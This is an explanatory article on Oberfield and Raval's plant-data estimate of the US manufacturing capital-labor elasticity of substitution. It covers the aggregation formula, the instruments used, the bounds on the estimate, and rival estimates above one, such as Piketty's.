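# Oberfield and Raval's estimate of the aggregate capital-labor elasticity of substitution

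## What the elasticity measures and why it was hard to estimate, 1932–2012

Oberfield and Raval (2021) estimated in *Micro Data and Macro Technology* that when the wage in US manufacturing rises 1 percent relative to the cost of using capital, the sector's capital per worker rises 0.5 to 0.7 percent. This response is the aggregate capital-labor elasticity of substitution. If capital per worker grows while technology stays the same, capital's share of income falls when the elasticity is below one and rises when it is above one.

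Ezra Oberfield is an economist at Princeton, and Devesh Raval works at the US Federal Trade Commission. They wanted to know the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor because economists disagreed about why labor's share of income in US manufacturing had fallen by more than 15 percentage points over several decades. Some blamed the growing supply of capital, while others blamed a fall in the demand for labor caused by automation or offshoring. How much of the decline in labor's share a larger supply of capital can explain depends on how easily capital can replace labor.

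### The elasticity and the division of income

The elasticity of substitution goes back to the British economist John Hicks, who in 1932 connected the division of income between workers and owners of capital to how readily capital and labor replace each other. The elasticity, σ, is the percentage change in the ratio of capital to labor, K/L, when the ratio of the wage to the rental price of capital, w/r, rises 1 percent. The rental price is what a year's use of a machine costs, whether a firm leases the machine or owns it and bears the interest and wear. If σ is 0.6 and labor becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to capital, firms use about 6 percent more capital per worker. A plant-level elasticity measures this response within one plant, while the aggregate elasticity measures it for a whole sector or economy and so includes shifts of production from some plants to others.

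Much of the literature works with the CES production function (short for constant elasticity of substitution), a formula for output in which σ is the same at every mix of inputs. Kenneth Arrow and three co-authors derived it in 1961. Oberfield and Raval write it for a single plant as

Y = [(A·K)^((σ−1)/σ) + (B·L)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y is output and A and B are the productivities of capital and labor. Doubling B has the same effect on output as doubling the workforce. At σ = 0 the formula describes fixed proportions, where a second machine without a second worker adds nothing; economists call this a Leontief technology. If σ is infinite, machines and workers are interchangeable. At σ = 1 it becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, long the standard choice in macroeconomics, in which the capital share (the part of income that goes to owners of capital) and the labor share (the part that goes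 to workers) stay constant however much capital there is.

The elasticity σ determines how a change in the relative wage, w/r, affects the split of income between capital and labor. Capital income is rK and labor income is wL, so their ratio equals K/L divided by w/r. If w/r rises by x percent, K/L rises by σx percent, and the ratio of capital income to labor income changes by (σ − 1)x percent. With σ at 0.6, a 10 percent rise in the relative wage lowers the ratio by about 4 percent, because firms buy more capital per worker but not enough to offset the higher relative wage. Economists call capital and labor gross complements when σ is below one and gross substitutes when it is above one.

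The elasticity, σ, also determines how relative prices respond to a change in quantities. Suppose capital per worker doubles while technology stays fixed. For firms to employ the new mix, the wage relative to the rental price of capital, w/r, has to rise by a factor of 2^(1/σ), so the ratio of capital income to labor income changes by a factor of 2^((σ−1)/σ).

| Elasticity | Rise in w/r | Capital income ÷ labor income | Capital share |
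|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3.2-fold | from 0.54 to 0.34 | from 35% to about 25% |
| 1 | 2-fold | stays at 0.54 | stays at 35% |
| 1.25 | 1.7-fold | from 0.54 to 0.62 | from 35% to about 38% |

If the elasticity is 0.6, firms will double their capital relative to labor only when the relative price of capital falls so far that its share of income drops by ten points.

An elasticity of one is also a threshold in growth theory. With σ below one, output in the CES formula can never exceed B·L, however much capital the economy has, because labor becomes the limiting input. Antràs (2004) points out in *Is the U.S. Aggregate Production Function Cobb-Douglas?* that when σ is above one, the extra output from one more unit of capital does not approach zero as capital accumulates, and under some further conditions an economy can grow forever without technical progress.

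### What time series leave open

The elasticity is defined with technology held fixed, but technology changes in real data. Hicks stressed that innovation is often not neutral. Neutral technical change raises the productivity of capital and labor in the same proportion and does not change the relative demand for them. The bias of technical change covers everything other than factor prices that shifts relative demand, including automation.

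Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978), in *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change*, proved that time series of output, inputs and marginal products (what one more unit of each input adds to output) cannot separate the elasticity from the bias of technical change. Suppose that over thirty years the wage doubles relative to the rental price of capital, and capital per worker also doubles, so income shares do not change. At least three explanations fit these data exactly. If the elasticity is one, technical change was neutral. If it is 0.5, the higher relative wage alone would have raised capital per worker by only 41 percent, and technical change biased toward capital accounts for the rest. If it is 1.5, the higher relative wage alone would have raised capital per worker by 183 percent, so technical change must have been biased toward labor.

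In the CES formula, someone who assumes an elasticity of 0.5 and someone who assumes 1.5 would both infer that labor's productivity doubled relative to capital's, but they would disagree about the effect. If substitution is hard, a firm needs fewer workers per machine when workers become more productive, whereas if it is easy, the firm shifts toward labor because labor has improved. More generally, for any elasticity other than one, A and B can be chosen each year to match that year's output and factor payments exactly, so these data can't test the assumed elasticity.

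Grossman and Oberfield (2022), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, compare the problem to estimating a demand curve from prices and quantities alone, when either demand or supply may have shifted. As with a demand curve, the solution is to find a change in prices from an outside source, in this case a change in factor prices that is unrelated to changes in technology. National statistics rarely contain one, so economists who used them had to make an assumption about technical change, and their estimates depended heavily on it.

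Early time-series estimates of the elasticity were mostly low. Arrow and his co-authors put it at 0.57, and Robert Lucas put it between 0.3 and 0.5 in 1969. Estimates from comparisons across industries were usually near one. In 1976 Ernst Berndt appeared to reconcile the two kinds of estimates when he found time-series estimates close to one as well, using more carefully constructed data for 1929–1968 and assuming neutral technical change. Economists cited his result as support for Cobb-Douglas for more than 25 years.

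Antràs first reproduced the finding of an elasticity of one with data on the US private sector for 1948–1998, then showed why it was close to inevitable. Income shares had been very stable since the war while capital per worker rose steadily. If technical change is neutral, only an elasticity of one fits both facts, so a regression that assumes neutrality will produce that estimate. When he allowed labor's productivity to grow at a different steady rate from capital's, the estimates generally fell significantly below one.

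In *Factor Substitution and Factor Augmenting Technical Progress in the US* (2004, published in a journal in 2007), Klump, McAdam and Willman went further and let the two rates of productivity growth change over time. They also estimated the production function jointly with the demand equations for capital and labor, and got an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7. Their survey of earlier US work, the source of most rows below, includes two studies that had already allowed for bias, by Paul David and Theo van de Klundert (1965) and Joseph Kalt (1978).

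| Study | Years of data | Assumed technical change | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow and co-authors (1961) | 1909–1949 | neutral | 0.57 |
| David and van de Klundert (1965) | 1899–1960 | biased | 0.32 |
| Berndt (1976) | 1929–1968 | neutral | 0.96–1.25 |
| Kalt (1978) | 1929–1967 | biased | 0.76 |
| Antràs | 1948–1998 | neutral | 0.94–1.02 |
| Antràs | 1948–1998 | biased | 0.6–0.9 |
| Klump and colleagues | 1953–1998 | biased | 0.5–0.7 |

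Berndt's and Kalt's estimates are the best two to compare because they cover almost the same years. But the assumption of neutral technical change doesn't explain all the differences between estimates. Data and method matter too, since the 1961 estimate was 0.57 even though it assumed neutrality.

Assuming neutral technical change pushes the estimate toward whatever elasticity would explain the trend in income shares without any bias, which is not always one. Raval (2019), in *What's Wrong with Capital in the Twenty-First Century's Model?*, estimated one equation under three assumptions about technical change, using US manufacturing data for 1970–2010, a period in which labor's share fell. The elasticity was 1.9 with neutral technical change, 0.56 with a constant rate of bias, and 0.69 with a changing rate. The two lower estimates are much less precise, because once a trend absorbs the long,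 smooth movements in factor prices, little variation remains from which to estimate the elasticity. The 95 percent confidence interval for the constant-bias estimate runs from 0.05 to 1.07.

It is harder to know how far to trust the estimates that allow for bias. When Klump and colleagues forced both productivities to grow at constant rates, the best statistical fit again had an elasticity of almost exactly one, but it implied that labor's productivity was shrinking by about 20 percent a year or more while capital's grew by over 75 percent. They rejected it as economically unreasonable. Stewart, in *Normalized CES Supply Systems*, later re-estimated their preferred model with different software and got 0.546, compared with their 0.556. He also attributed the solutions near one largely to the system of equations breaking down at exactly one. The calculation behind the figure of about 0.55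 therefore seems solid.

Leon-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010), in *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, used simulations to show that joint estimation recovers the elasticity better than single equations do, and that it works well under some conditions. But the method still requires assuming a form for the path of technical change, and Grossman and Oberfield object that nobody can test that assumption without already knowing the elasticity. They also worry that a time trend may absorb the long-run movements in prices and inputs, leaving only brief fluctuations, to which firms respond less than to lasting changes. The estimates would then be too low for questions about the long run.

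Economists who agree that the elasticity is below one can still disagree about how technology has changed. Antràs found capital's productivity falling by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points a year, while Klump and colleagues found it rising by about 0.4. Raval attributes most of the gap to the different price series they used for capital goods.

### Why a plant-level estimate was not enough

One way around the theorem is to study individual plants instead of national totals. Wages differ from place to place, partly for reasons unrelated to any one plant's technology, and economists can use those differences to estimate how a plant changes its mix of capital and labor. But this gives a plant-level elasticity, which the economist Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955 can differ greatly from the aggregate one.

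In Houthakker's model, each plant combines capital and labor in fixed proportions, so it cannot substitute one for the other. Each plant also has limited capacity, so total output can grow only if more plants operate. Input requirements differ across plants according to a Pareto distribution, the lopsided pattern also seen in top incomes, as Jones (2004) explains in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*. Added together, the plants behave like a Cobb-Douglas economy, with an elasticity of one.

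The substitution happens between plants. Suppose 100 plants have one machine and three workers each, and another 100 have three machines and one worker each, for a total of 400 machines and 400 workers. Wages rise, and half of the labor-heavy plants close because they can no longer cover their costs. That leaves 350 machines and 250 workers in production, so the number of machines per worker rises from 1 to 1.4 even though no surviving plant has changed how it produces.

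Jones applied a similar idea to a single firm choosing among many production techniques. Each technique allows little substitution, but if the techniques discovered through research follow Pareto distributions, switching between them again produces a Cobb-Douglas relation. This is one reason to suspect that the elasticity is higher when firms have time to adopt new techniques than when they use only their existing ones.

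Both results depend heavily on the Pareto pattern. David Levhari pointed out in 1968 that other distributions of plants give other aggregate elasticities, so an aggregate elasticity of one is a special case, and it may not apply to the United States. In an early version of their paper, Oberfield and Raval (2012) noted that Houthakker's assumptions imply no relation between a plant's size and capital's share of its costs, whereas in US manufacturing larger plants tend to have higher capital shares. A plant-level elasticity of one half was therefore compatible with an aggregate elasticity of one, or with a figure barely above one half. The aggregate figure depended on how much plants differed in their use of capital, which could be measured from census records.

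## How Oberfield and Raval built the estimate from plant data, 2012–2021

When wages rise, a manufacturing sector can shift toward capital in two ways. Each plant can use more machines per worker. Customers can also move to plants that already rely heavily on machines, because those plants' costs rise less and they can charge relatively less. Oberfield and Raval derived a formula that combines the two responses, then estimated each of its terms from records of US plants.

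### The aggregation formula

In its simplest form the formula is

σ_agg = (1 − χ)·σ + χ·ε

where σ_agg is the aggregate elasticity and σ is the plant-level elasticity. The elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which a plant's sales fall when its price rises 1 percent relative to its competitors' prices. The heterogeneity index, χ, is a number from 0 to 1 for how much plants differ in capital share. The aggregate elasticity is therefore a weighted average of how easily plants replace workers with machines and how easily customers switch between plants. Sato derived the same result in 1975 for an economy with two goods.

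The capital share of plant i, α_i, is the fraction of the plant's spending on capital and labor that goes to capital. The plant's weight, θ_i, is its fraction of the whole sector's spending on the two. The sector's capital share, α, is the average of the α_i, weighted by the θ_i. It can change because plants change their mix of inputs or because some plants grow relative to others.

If the relative wage, w/r, rises 1 percent, the ratio of capital cost to labor cost within plant i changes by (σ − 1) percent. This changes the plant's capital share, α_i, by α_i(1 − α_i)(σ − 1) percentage points.

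The plant's size changes too. Labor makes up 1 − α_i of its costs, so its cost per unit of output rises by (1 − α_i) percent relative to the rental price of capital. The sector's average unit cost rises by (1 − α) percent, so plant i's unit cost falls by (α_i − α) percent relative to the average. If prices change in proportion to costs, its unit sales rise by ε(α_i − α) percent relative to the average. Its spending on capital and labor rises by less, (ε − 1)(α_i − α) percent, because each unit now costs relatively less to make.

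Adding up both effects over all plants and dividing by α(1 − α), which converts a change in the capital share into a change in the ratio of capital income to labor income, gives

σ_agg − 1 = (1 − χ)(σ − 1) + χ(ε − 1), where χ = Σ θ_i(α_i − α)² / [α(1 − α)]

Adding one to both sides produces the formula. The index χ is the size-weighted variance of capital shares across plants, divided by the largest variance possible given the average capital share. It is 0 when all plants have the same capital share, and 1 when some plants use only capital and the rest use only labor.

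In a hypothetical example, two plants of equal size have a plant-level elasticity of 0.4 and face a demand elasticity of 4. If their capital shares are 0.2 and 0.4, the average is 0.3, the variance is 0.01, and χ is 0.01/0.21, or about 0.05. The aggregate elasticity is then about 0.57. A 10 percent rise in wages raises costs by about 8 percent at one plant and 6 percent at the other, so few customers switch plants. If the capital shares are instead 0 and 0.6, the average is still 0.3, but χ is 0.43 and the aggregate elasticity is about 1.9. Capital and labor are gross complements in the first case and gross substitutes in the second, even though the capital share calculated from sector totals would be the same in both.

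The formula holds for small changes in factor prices, given the plants that exist at the time. Oberfield and Raval did not assume that the manufacturing sector as a whole follows a CES production function or that its elasticity stays the same from one decade to the next.

### Materials and industries

Real plants also buy materials, which weakens the pull of customers toward capital-heavy plants. If materials make up half of a plant's costs, a 2 percent gap in the cost of capital and labor produces only about a 1 percent gap in price. Plants can also respond to higher wages by buying in more parts and making fewer themselves. Oberfield and Raval therefore replaced the demand elasticity with a "scale elasticity",

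s·ζ + (1 − s)·ε

where s is an average of materials' share of total cost and ζ is the elasticity of substitution between materials and the plant's capital and labor taken together.

Oberfield and Raval inferred the demand elasticity, ε, from profit margins. A firm that maximizes profit charges ε/(ε − 1) times its cost, so revenue of 1.25 times cost implies an elasticity of 5. Across industries in 1987, the estimates ranged from 3 to 7 and averaged 5.0. The materials share averaged 0.52, and ζ, which they estimated from differences in local wages, was 1.03. Together these values give a scale elasticity of about 2.9, well below the demand elasticity.

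This way of inferring ε relies on a simple model of pricing. To check it, Oberfield and Raval used their 2014 draft to estimate demand directly for several uniform products whose prices and quantities the Census Bureau records. The average industry elasticity for those products was 0.52, compared with 0.54 using the margin method. They also calculated that their estimate for manufacturing in 1987 would fall from 0.71 to 0.67 if plants passed on only three-quarters of a cost increase to customers.

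Oberfield and Raval then applied the formula a second time, with industries in place of plants, to go from single industries to all of manufacturing. The elasticity of demand is much lower at this level, because a buyer can replace one firm's chairs with another's more easily than chairs with chemicals. Their estimates of it centered on one, and they used that value. Industries also differ less in capital share than plants do, with an index of 0.07, so shifts between industries add little to the aggregate elasticity.

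### The spread of capital shares

The plant records come from two government surveys. The Census of Manufactures covers more than 180,000 plants every five years, excluding very small ones. The Annual Survey of Manufactures follows about 50,000, including all the largest. The census has data on capital only from 1987, so Oberfield and Raval used it to estimate elasticities for 1987 to 2007, and used the annual survey to measure the spread of capital shares and the use of materials back to 1972. They multiplied each plant's stock of buildings and equipment by a rental rate, which they calculated from depreciation, taxes, the price of capital goods and a real return of 3.5 percent.

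Plants in the same industry differ a good deal in their capital shares. In *The Micro Elasticity of Substitution and Non-Neutral Technology* (2018; journal publication 2019), Raval compared 1987 capital shares within narrowly defined industries. In the median industry, the plant at the 90th percentile had a capital share 3.6 times that of the plant at the 10th. These differences partly persisted. After ten years, plants' ratios of capital cost to labor cost still had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.37 with their earlier values, so temporary data errors can't account for all of the spread.

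Even so, the heterogeneity index averaged only about 0.1 across industries in 1987 and was below 0.2 in all of them. This is less odd than it looks. At an average capital share of 0.3, an index of 0.1 already implies a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. For an index of 0.2, Oberfield and Raval calculated, the gap between capital-heavy and labor-heavy plants would have to be more than three times as wide as in the data. (They measured the gap by comparing the 90th and 10th percentiles of the ratio of capital cost to labor cost.)

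Random errors in the records could inflate the index, while the Census Bureau's practice of filling in missing answers with estimates could shrink it. Both probably matter less at large plants, which account for most of the index.

The index is near 0.1, so the plant-level elasticity gets about 90 percent of the weight in each industry's estimate.

### Estimating the plant-level elasticity

Raval estimated the plant-level elasticity by comparing plants in places with different wages. His unit of place was the commuting zone, a cluster of counties among which many people travel to work; there are 722 in the lower 48 states. For each census year he ran the regression

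log(rK/wL) = β·log(local wage) + controls

where rK/wL is a plant's ratio of capital cost to labor cost. The controls are the plant's detailed industry, its age and whether its owner has other plants. The coefficient β equals σ − 1. In 1987, the cost ratio fell by about 20 percent as the local wage rose by about 50 percent, which implies an elasticity slightly below one half.

The local wage is an average from household surveys, adjusted for workers' education, experience and other characteristics. Labor cost is the plant's payroll, so a plant with more skilled workers counts as using more labor. Because the wage and payroll figures come from different sources, an error in one does not automatically appear in the other. Wage differences between places also persist, with a correlation of 0.93 between local wages in 1990 and 2000, so plants have had time to adjust to them and the regression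 measures a long-run response.

Without further corrections, the estimates ranged from 0.29 to 0.47 across the five census years. When Raval ran the regression separately for 19 broad industries using 1987 data, all the elasticities were below one, and he could statistically reject a value of one for 17 of them.

The main threat to these estimates is that wages may be high in some places because of the technology or skills there. If workers in one city are 10 percent more productive than elsewhere, in ways the surveys don't measure, and earn 10 percent more, an hour of effective work costs the same there as anywhere else. Plants then have no reason to change how they divide their spending between capital and labor. The regression would show no response to the wage, which implies an elasticity of one. If the true elasticity is below one, the estimate will therefore be too high.

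The usual remedy is an instrument, a variable that moves local wages but has no other connection with how plants produce. Raval used three sets of them:

- The first follows a method of the economist Timothy Bartik. It predicts local job growth from the area's initial mix of industries and each industry's national growth. If health care expands nationwide, factories in a town with many hospitals have to compete harder for workers. Raval left manufacturing industries out of the calculation.
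- Paul Beaudry, David Green and Benjamin Sand devised the second, which uses the fact that some industries pay more than others for similar work. When well-paid industries grow, or their pay advantage does, local workers can bargain for more elsewhere too.
- The third consists of natural amenities such as sunshine, humidity, temperature and the slope of the land. People accept lower wages to live in pleasant places.

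The table shows the results, along with a check that compares only plants belonging to the same firm.

| Census year | No instrument | Bartik | Beaudry-Green-Sand | Amenities | Same-firm comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 1992 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| 1997 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| 2002 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
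| 2007 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

The instruments give elasticities of roughly 0.3 to 0.6. Part of the small increase over the first column arises because the Bartik and Beaudry-Green-Sand estimates measure wages as average payroll per employee, which does not adjust for skill. Switching to this measure raises the uninstrumented estimates by about 0.13.

None of the instruments is beyond doubt. Loukas Karabarbounis, an economist, discussed the 2014 draft, which used only the Bartik instrument, at a conference. He objected that an area's initial mix of industries may itself reflect lasting differences in local technology. The amenity instruments avoid this objection because they don't depend on industry mix, but in every census year Raval statistically rejected the assumption that they are unrelated to other influences on plants. For each of the other two sets of instruments, he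 rejected it in two of the five years. Further tests led him to conclude that the violations were small and came mostly from a few of the amenities. The better reason for confidence is that amenities and industry mix lead to similar elasticities, even though they would probably go wrong in different ways.

A second threat to the estimate is that the regression assumes the cost of capital is the same everywhere. Buildings might cost more where wages are high, but counting only equipment gives almost the same elasticity. Allowing for differences between states, such as investment subsidies, also changes it little. Borrowing costs differ between firms, so Raval also compared plants within the same firm. Only this check changes the elasticity much, raising it to about 0.55 to 0.65, roughly 0.2 above the baseline.

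Oberfield and Raval think the same-firm figures may be too high. Some firms pay similar wages at all their plants, perhaps because employees would see large differences as unfair. The gap in local wages is then larger than the gap the plants actually face, so the plants' response looks too small, which again pushes the estimate toward one. Oberfield and Raval supported this explanation by finding that wages vary less across areas among plants of the same firm than among plants in general. But they did not rule out the other explanation, that capital is cheaper for firms in high-wage areas and the baseline is too low.

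Plants might also choose their locations based on wages. If labor-heavy plants gather in low-wage areas, the regression would count that choice as substitution. To check this, Raval looked at industries with plants in almost every area, such as ready-mixed concrete, which cannot be shipped very far. In the 2014 draft, Oberfield and Raval reported average elasticities of 0.49 in 1987 and 0.61 in 1997 for ten such industries, close to that draft's estimates for all plants.

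The regression also assumes that all plants in an industry have the same elasticity. Oberfield and Raval (2021) dropped this assumption in several ways in *Supplement to “Micro Data and Macro Technology”*. Their average estimate over the five census years rose from 0.39 to between 0.44 and 0.51, and they regard 0.51 as an upper bound.

### Adding up the parts for 1987

In the published calculation for 1987, the plant-level elasticity averages 0.43 across industries, the heterogeneity index 0.1 and the scale elasticity 2.9. The average industry elasticity is then

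0.9 × 0.43 + 0.1 × 2.9 ≈ 0.68

Shifts between industries raise the figure for manufacturing as a whole to 0.72. Oberfield and Raval report that substitution within plants accounts for 68 percent of substitution at the industry level and 58 percent for the whole sector. (Those shares come from their detailed calculation, and the rounded averages above do not reproduce them.)

For the average industry's elasticity to reach one with the other two averages unchanged, the heterogeneity index would have to be about 0.23, more than twice its average and higher than in any of the industries. Alternatively, the plant-level elasticity would have to be about 0.79. Using the same-firm estimate for 1987, 0.57, would raise the average industry's elasticity noticeably, to about 0.80, but capital and labor would remain gross complements.

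In their 2012 draft, Oberfield and Raval measured the spread of capital shares in India's manufacturing census and found an average index of 0.30, which is above 0.23 and three times the US figure. Keeping the plant-level and demand elasticities at their US values, they calculated an aggregate elasticity of 1.11 for Indian manufacturing. They got 0.81 for Chile and 0.85 for Colombia. These figures show how much the mix of plants can matter, but not whether Indian plants respond to wages as American ones do.

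### Changes over time and between drafts

Oberfield and Raval calculated how the US aggregate elasticity changed over time in two ways. In the first, they held the plant-level and demand elasticities at their 1997 values and let only the mix of plants and their use of materials change. The aggregate elasticity fell from 0.60 in 1972 to 0.54 in 2007. In the second, they let everything change, including those elasticities, and the aggregate elasticity fell from 0.72 in 1987 to 0.54 in 2007.

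About half of the larger fall comes from the demand elasticity, which dropped from 5.0 to 3.3 as plants' revenue grew relative to their costs. Much of the rest comes from the average plant-level elasticity, which fell from 0.48 in 1992 to 0.34 in 1997. That drop may be partly due to measurement. It doesn't appear in the same-firm estimates, and when Raval used payroll per employee as the local wage, the elasticity for all plants fell only from 0.52 to 0.48 between those years, then reached 0.58 in 2007.

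Earlier drafts also described the trend differently. In their 2012 draft, Oberfield and Raval found that the elasticity was rising, mainly because capital shares had become more varied and plants were spending less of their budgets on materials. In the 2014 draft, they described it as stable at about 0.7.

| | 2012 draft | 2014 draft | 2021 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant-level elasticity, 1987 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
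| Scale elasticity, 1987 | 2.12 | 2.26 | 2.9 |
| Average industry elasticity, 1987 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Aggregate elasticity, 1987 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Change over time | up to 0.79 in 1997 | from 0.67 in 1972 to 0.75 in 2007 | from 0.60 in 1972 to 0.54 in 2007 (elasticities fixed at 1997 values) |

Between the 2014 draft and the article, Oberfield and Raval replaced metropolitan areas with commuting zones, changed how they measured capital in the census and re-estimated the elasticities for more years. The aggregate estimate for 1987 barely changed, partly because a lower plant-level elasticity happened to offset a higher scale elasticity. In the 2014 draft, they put the standard error of the aggregate estimate at only 0.03 and warned that the choice of specification was probably a bigger source of uncertainty. The change in the 2007 estimate across drafts, from 0.75 to 0.54, supports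 this.

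## How the estimate holds up against its limits and its rivals, 2014–2026

Oberfield and Raval's formula takes the existing plants as given, but a rise in wages also makes some plants close and others open. Oberfield and Raval concluded that their baseline estimate is an upper bound in a model where plants can open and close. Houthakker's model might suggest that leaving out closures makes the estimate too low, because closures were the only source of substitution in that model.

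### Plants that open and close

Oberfield and Raval estimate their plant-level elasticity by comparing high-wage areas with low-wage ones, so it already includes the effects of plants opening and closing. If high wages have driven labor-heavy plants out of an area, the remaining plants have a higher average capital share, and the difference appears in the regression as substitution. The elasticity between materials and other inputs also includes these effects.

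Oberfield and Raval's estimate of the demand elasticity is probably too high as well. They inferred it from the ratio of revenue to total cost. If part of that cost is overhead, which doesn't grow with output, the true markup is larger than the ratio implies, and customers are less sensitive to price. Allowing for all this, they put the upper bound on the aggregate capital-labor elasticity at 0.65 on average across the census years.

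For a lower bound, they followed individual plants that appeared in at least three censuses in a row, which leaves out openings and closures. They related each plant's capital per worker to its own level five and ten years earlier and to the current relative wage. A 1 percent rise in the relative wage raised capital per worker by 0.21 percent in the short run and by 0.34 percent once the plant had fully adjusted. They then gave the other elasticities the lowest values their model allows, one for demand and zero for materials. With the 1987 averages for the heterogeneity index and the materials share, the industry elasticity is

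0.9 × 0.34 + 0.1 × 0.48 ≈ 0.35

which matches the average lower bound they report.

The panel estimate is less certain than the bound suggests. The short-run figure has a standard error of 0.09, and in Oberfield and Raval's other versions with both the five-year and ten-year terms, the long-run elasticity ranges from 0.26 to 0.61. But Chirinko, Fazzari and Meyer, using data on individual US public companies, and Barnes, Price and Barriel, using data on individual British ones, both estimated an elasticity of 0.4. They used long-run changes in the cost of capital, so a flaw in the local wage data could not have produced their results.

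The upper bound also depends on what it costs to start and run a plant. If those costs include an owner's unpaid time, the elasticity for all labor, paid and unpaid, is about 0.07 higher than the baseline but still well below one.

### When wages steer innovation

The baseline estimate holds technology fixed, but a lasting rise in wages may change what inventors work on. Daron Acemoglu developed the theory of this "directed" technical change in the early 2000s, and Oberfield and Raval built a version of the theory to see how such change would affect their estimate.

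In their model, inventors create new inputs that work either with capital or with labor. When the elasticity is below one, higher wages raise the share of spending that goes to labor, so inputs that work with labor become more profitable to invent. These inventions make the labor side of production cheaper. Since capital and labor are gross complements, plants then spend relatively less on the labor side, which undoes part of the original rise in labor's share. The long-run elasticity, σ_long, is related to the baseline elasticity, σ, by

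σ_long − 1 = (σ − 1) / [1 + m(1 − σ)]

where m is a positive number that is larger when innovation responds more strongly. If σ is 0.6, the long-run elasticity is 0.71 when m is 1 and 0.87 when m is 5. It approaches one as m grows but never passes it. Oberfield and Raval did not estimate m, so the model limits the long-run elasticity to a range without saying where in the range it lies.

The model also covers only inventions that help either capital or labor do the job it already does. It leaves out automation, in which machines take over work from people, so the ceiling of one does not apply there.

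### Local wages and national wages

The aggregate elasticity describes the response to a rise in wages across a whole country, whereas the plant-level regressions compare areas with different wages. Plants might respond differently to a national wage rise than to local wage differences for several reasons.

The local estimate would be too high if labor-heavy plants settle in low-wage areas, because a national rise in wages would not cause the same sorting.

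Firms may prefer to run all their plants the same way, which would make the local estimate too low. Suppose wages rise in Chicago and a firm responds by automating its plants in both Chicago and Memphis. Comparing the two cities would show no difference, even though the firm replaced workers in both. If this were common, plants in multi-plant firms should respond less to local wages than other plants, but Oberfield and Raval found a higher elasticity when they compared plants within firms. They suspect that uniform pay within firms inflates that figure, so it is only weak evidence against the problem.

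Innovation would also make the local estimate too low. If inventors respond to high wages in one area with new inputs that plants everywhere can buy, comparing areas in a single year does not reveal the effect. In the model above, correcting for this moves the estimate toward one.

Oberfield and Raval gauged the net bias from sorting and innovation by testing whether plants respond to wages elsewhere in their state as well as to wages in their own area. They found no large response to wages elsewhere, so either both biases are small or they roughly cancel out, although the test can't detect innovations that spread worldwide.

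In *Web Appendix for Micro Data and Macro Technology*, Oberfield and Raval (2020) also checked their estimate without the aggregation formula. They added up the plant records for each industry in each area and estimated the elasticity from the totals. For narrowly defined industries they got 0.45 to 0.70, close to the industry elasticities they had built up from plants. The method failed for manufacturing as a whole, where the elasticity was between 1.1 and 1.6 when every area counted equally, and zero or negative when areas with more output counted more. They attribute this to differences in industry mix, since an area full of oil refineries has more capital per worker than one full of clothing factories, whatever its wages.

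### Beyond US manufacturing

All this evidence comes from US manufacturing and ends in 2007. Manufacturing's share of US value added fell from 24 percent in 1970 to 13 percent by 2010, and its share of employment fell from 27 to 8 percent. The estimate is also a poor guide to the effects of large changes in factor prices. If the cost of capital fell tenfold, firms might adopt techniques that no plant in the census was using.

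The United States has no comparable plant records of capital outside manufacturing. To illustrate a possible elasticity for the whole economy, Oberfield and Raval used their own formula to combine other economists' elasticities for manufacturing and services. They got 0.62 with figures from Alvarez-Cuadrado, Long and Poschke, and 0.76 with figures from Herrendorf, Herrington and Valentinyi. Shifts of spending between the two sectors add almost nothing to these results, because capital's share is 35 percent in manufacturing and 36 percent in services. The whole-economy figure is essentially an average of the borrowed elasticities, which were estimated from sector totals. Economists can't use such totals to separate substitution from technical change without further assumptions.

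In their 2014 draft, Oberfield and Raval repeated their calculations for Chile, Colombia and India and found higher elasticities than in the United States, with India's above one. Wider variation in capital shares accounted for about 70 percent of the gap between the United States and both India and Chile. With these elasticities, cheaper capital would raise labor's share in US manufacturing but lower it in India.

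### Rival estimates above one

In 2014, two prominent studies put the elasticity above one. Both attributed falling labor shares to the growth of capital, an explanation that works only if capital and labor are gross substitutes.

Thomas Piketty predicted in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that slower economic growth would raise capital's share of income. In his model, the ratio of capital to national income settles at the savings rate divided by the growth rate. If people save 12 percent of income and growth falls from 3 to 1 percent, capital rises from 4 to 12 times annual income. If capital's share starts at 30 percent, this tripling raises it to about 43 percent with an elasticity of 1.5, but lowers it to about 14 percent with an elasticity of 0.6.

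Piketty inferred an elasticity of 1.3 to 1.6 from the history of rich countries, where capital's share and the ratio of capital to income both fell in the first half of the twentieth century and rose again after 1980. Raval ran a regression based on this reasoning for France, Germany, Britain and the United States and got 1.34, so Piketty's estimate follows from his data and assumptions. The objections are to those data and assumptions.

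Piketty measured capital by its market value, which can change when the capital used in production does not. If investors fear that a government will nationalize a factory, its market value falls even though its machines are the same. The economist Matthew Rognlie and others stressed how much of the recent rise in wealth came from house prices. When Raval removed capital gains from the data, the fall and recovery in the capital-income ratio disappeared in all four countries. This correction is imperfect because it also removes intangible capital such as patents and brands.

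Rognlie also showed that Piketty's estimate is not comparable with most others, because Piketty subtracted depreciation (the wear on capital) from income and most others do not. Suppose capital earns 10 percent a year and loses 4 percent to wear. If the return falls by one point, it falls by 10 percent before depreciation (from 10 to 9) but by 17 percent after it (from 6 to 5). The same change in capital per worker then implies a lower elasticity when depreciation is subtracted. Raval calculated that Piketty's range corresponds to 1.7 to 2.1 on the usual basis, which is even further from Oberfield and Raval's estimate.

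Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez identified the most serious problem. Piketty's method works only if capital's productivity was constant, or at least unrelated to the amount of capital, over a century that included two world wars and the spread of electricity and computers.

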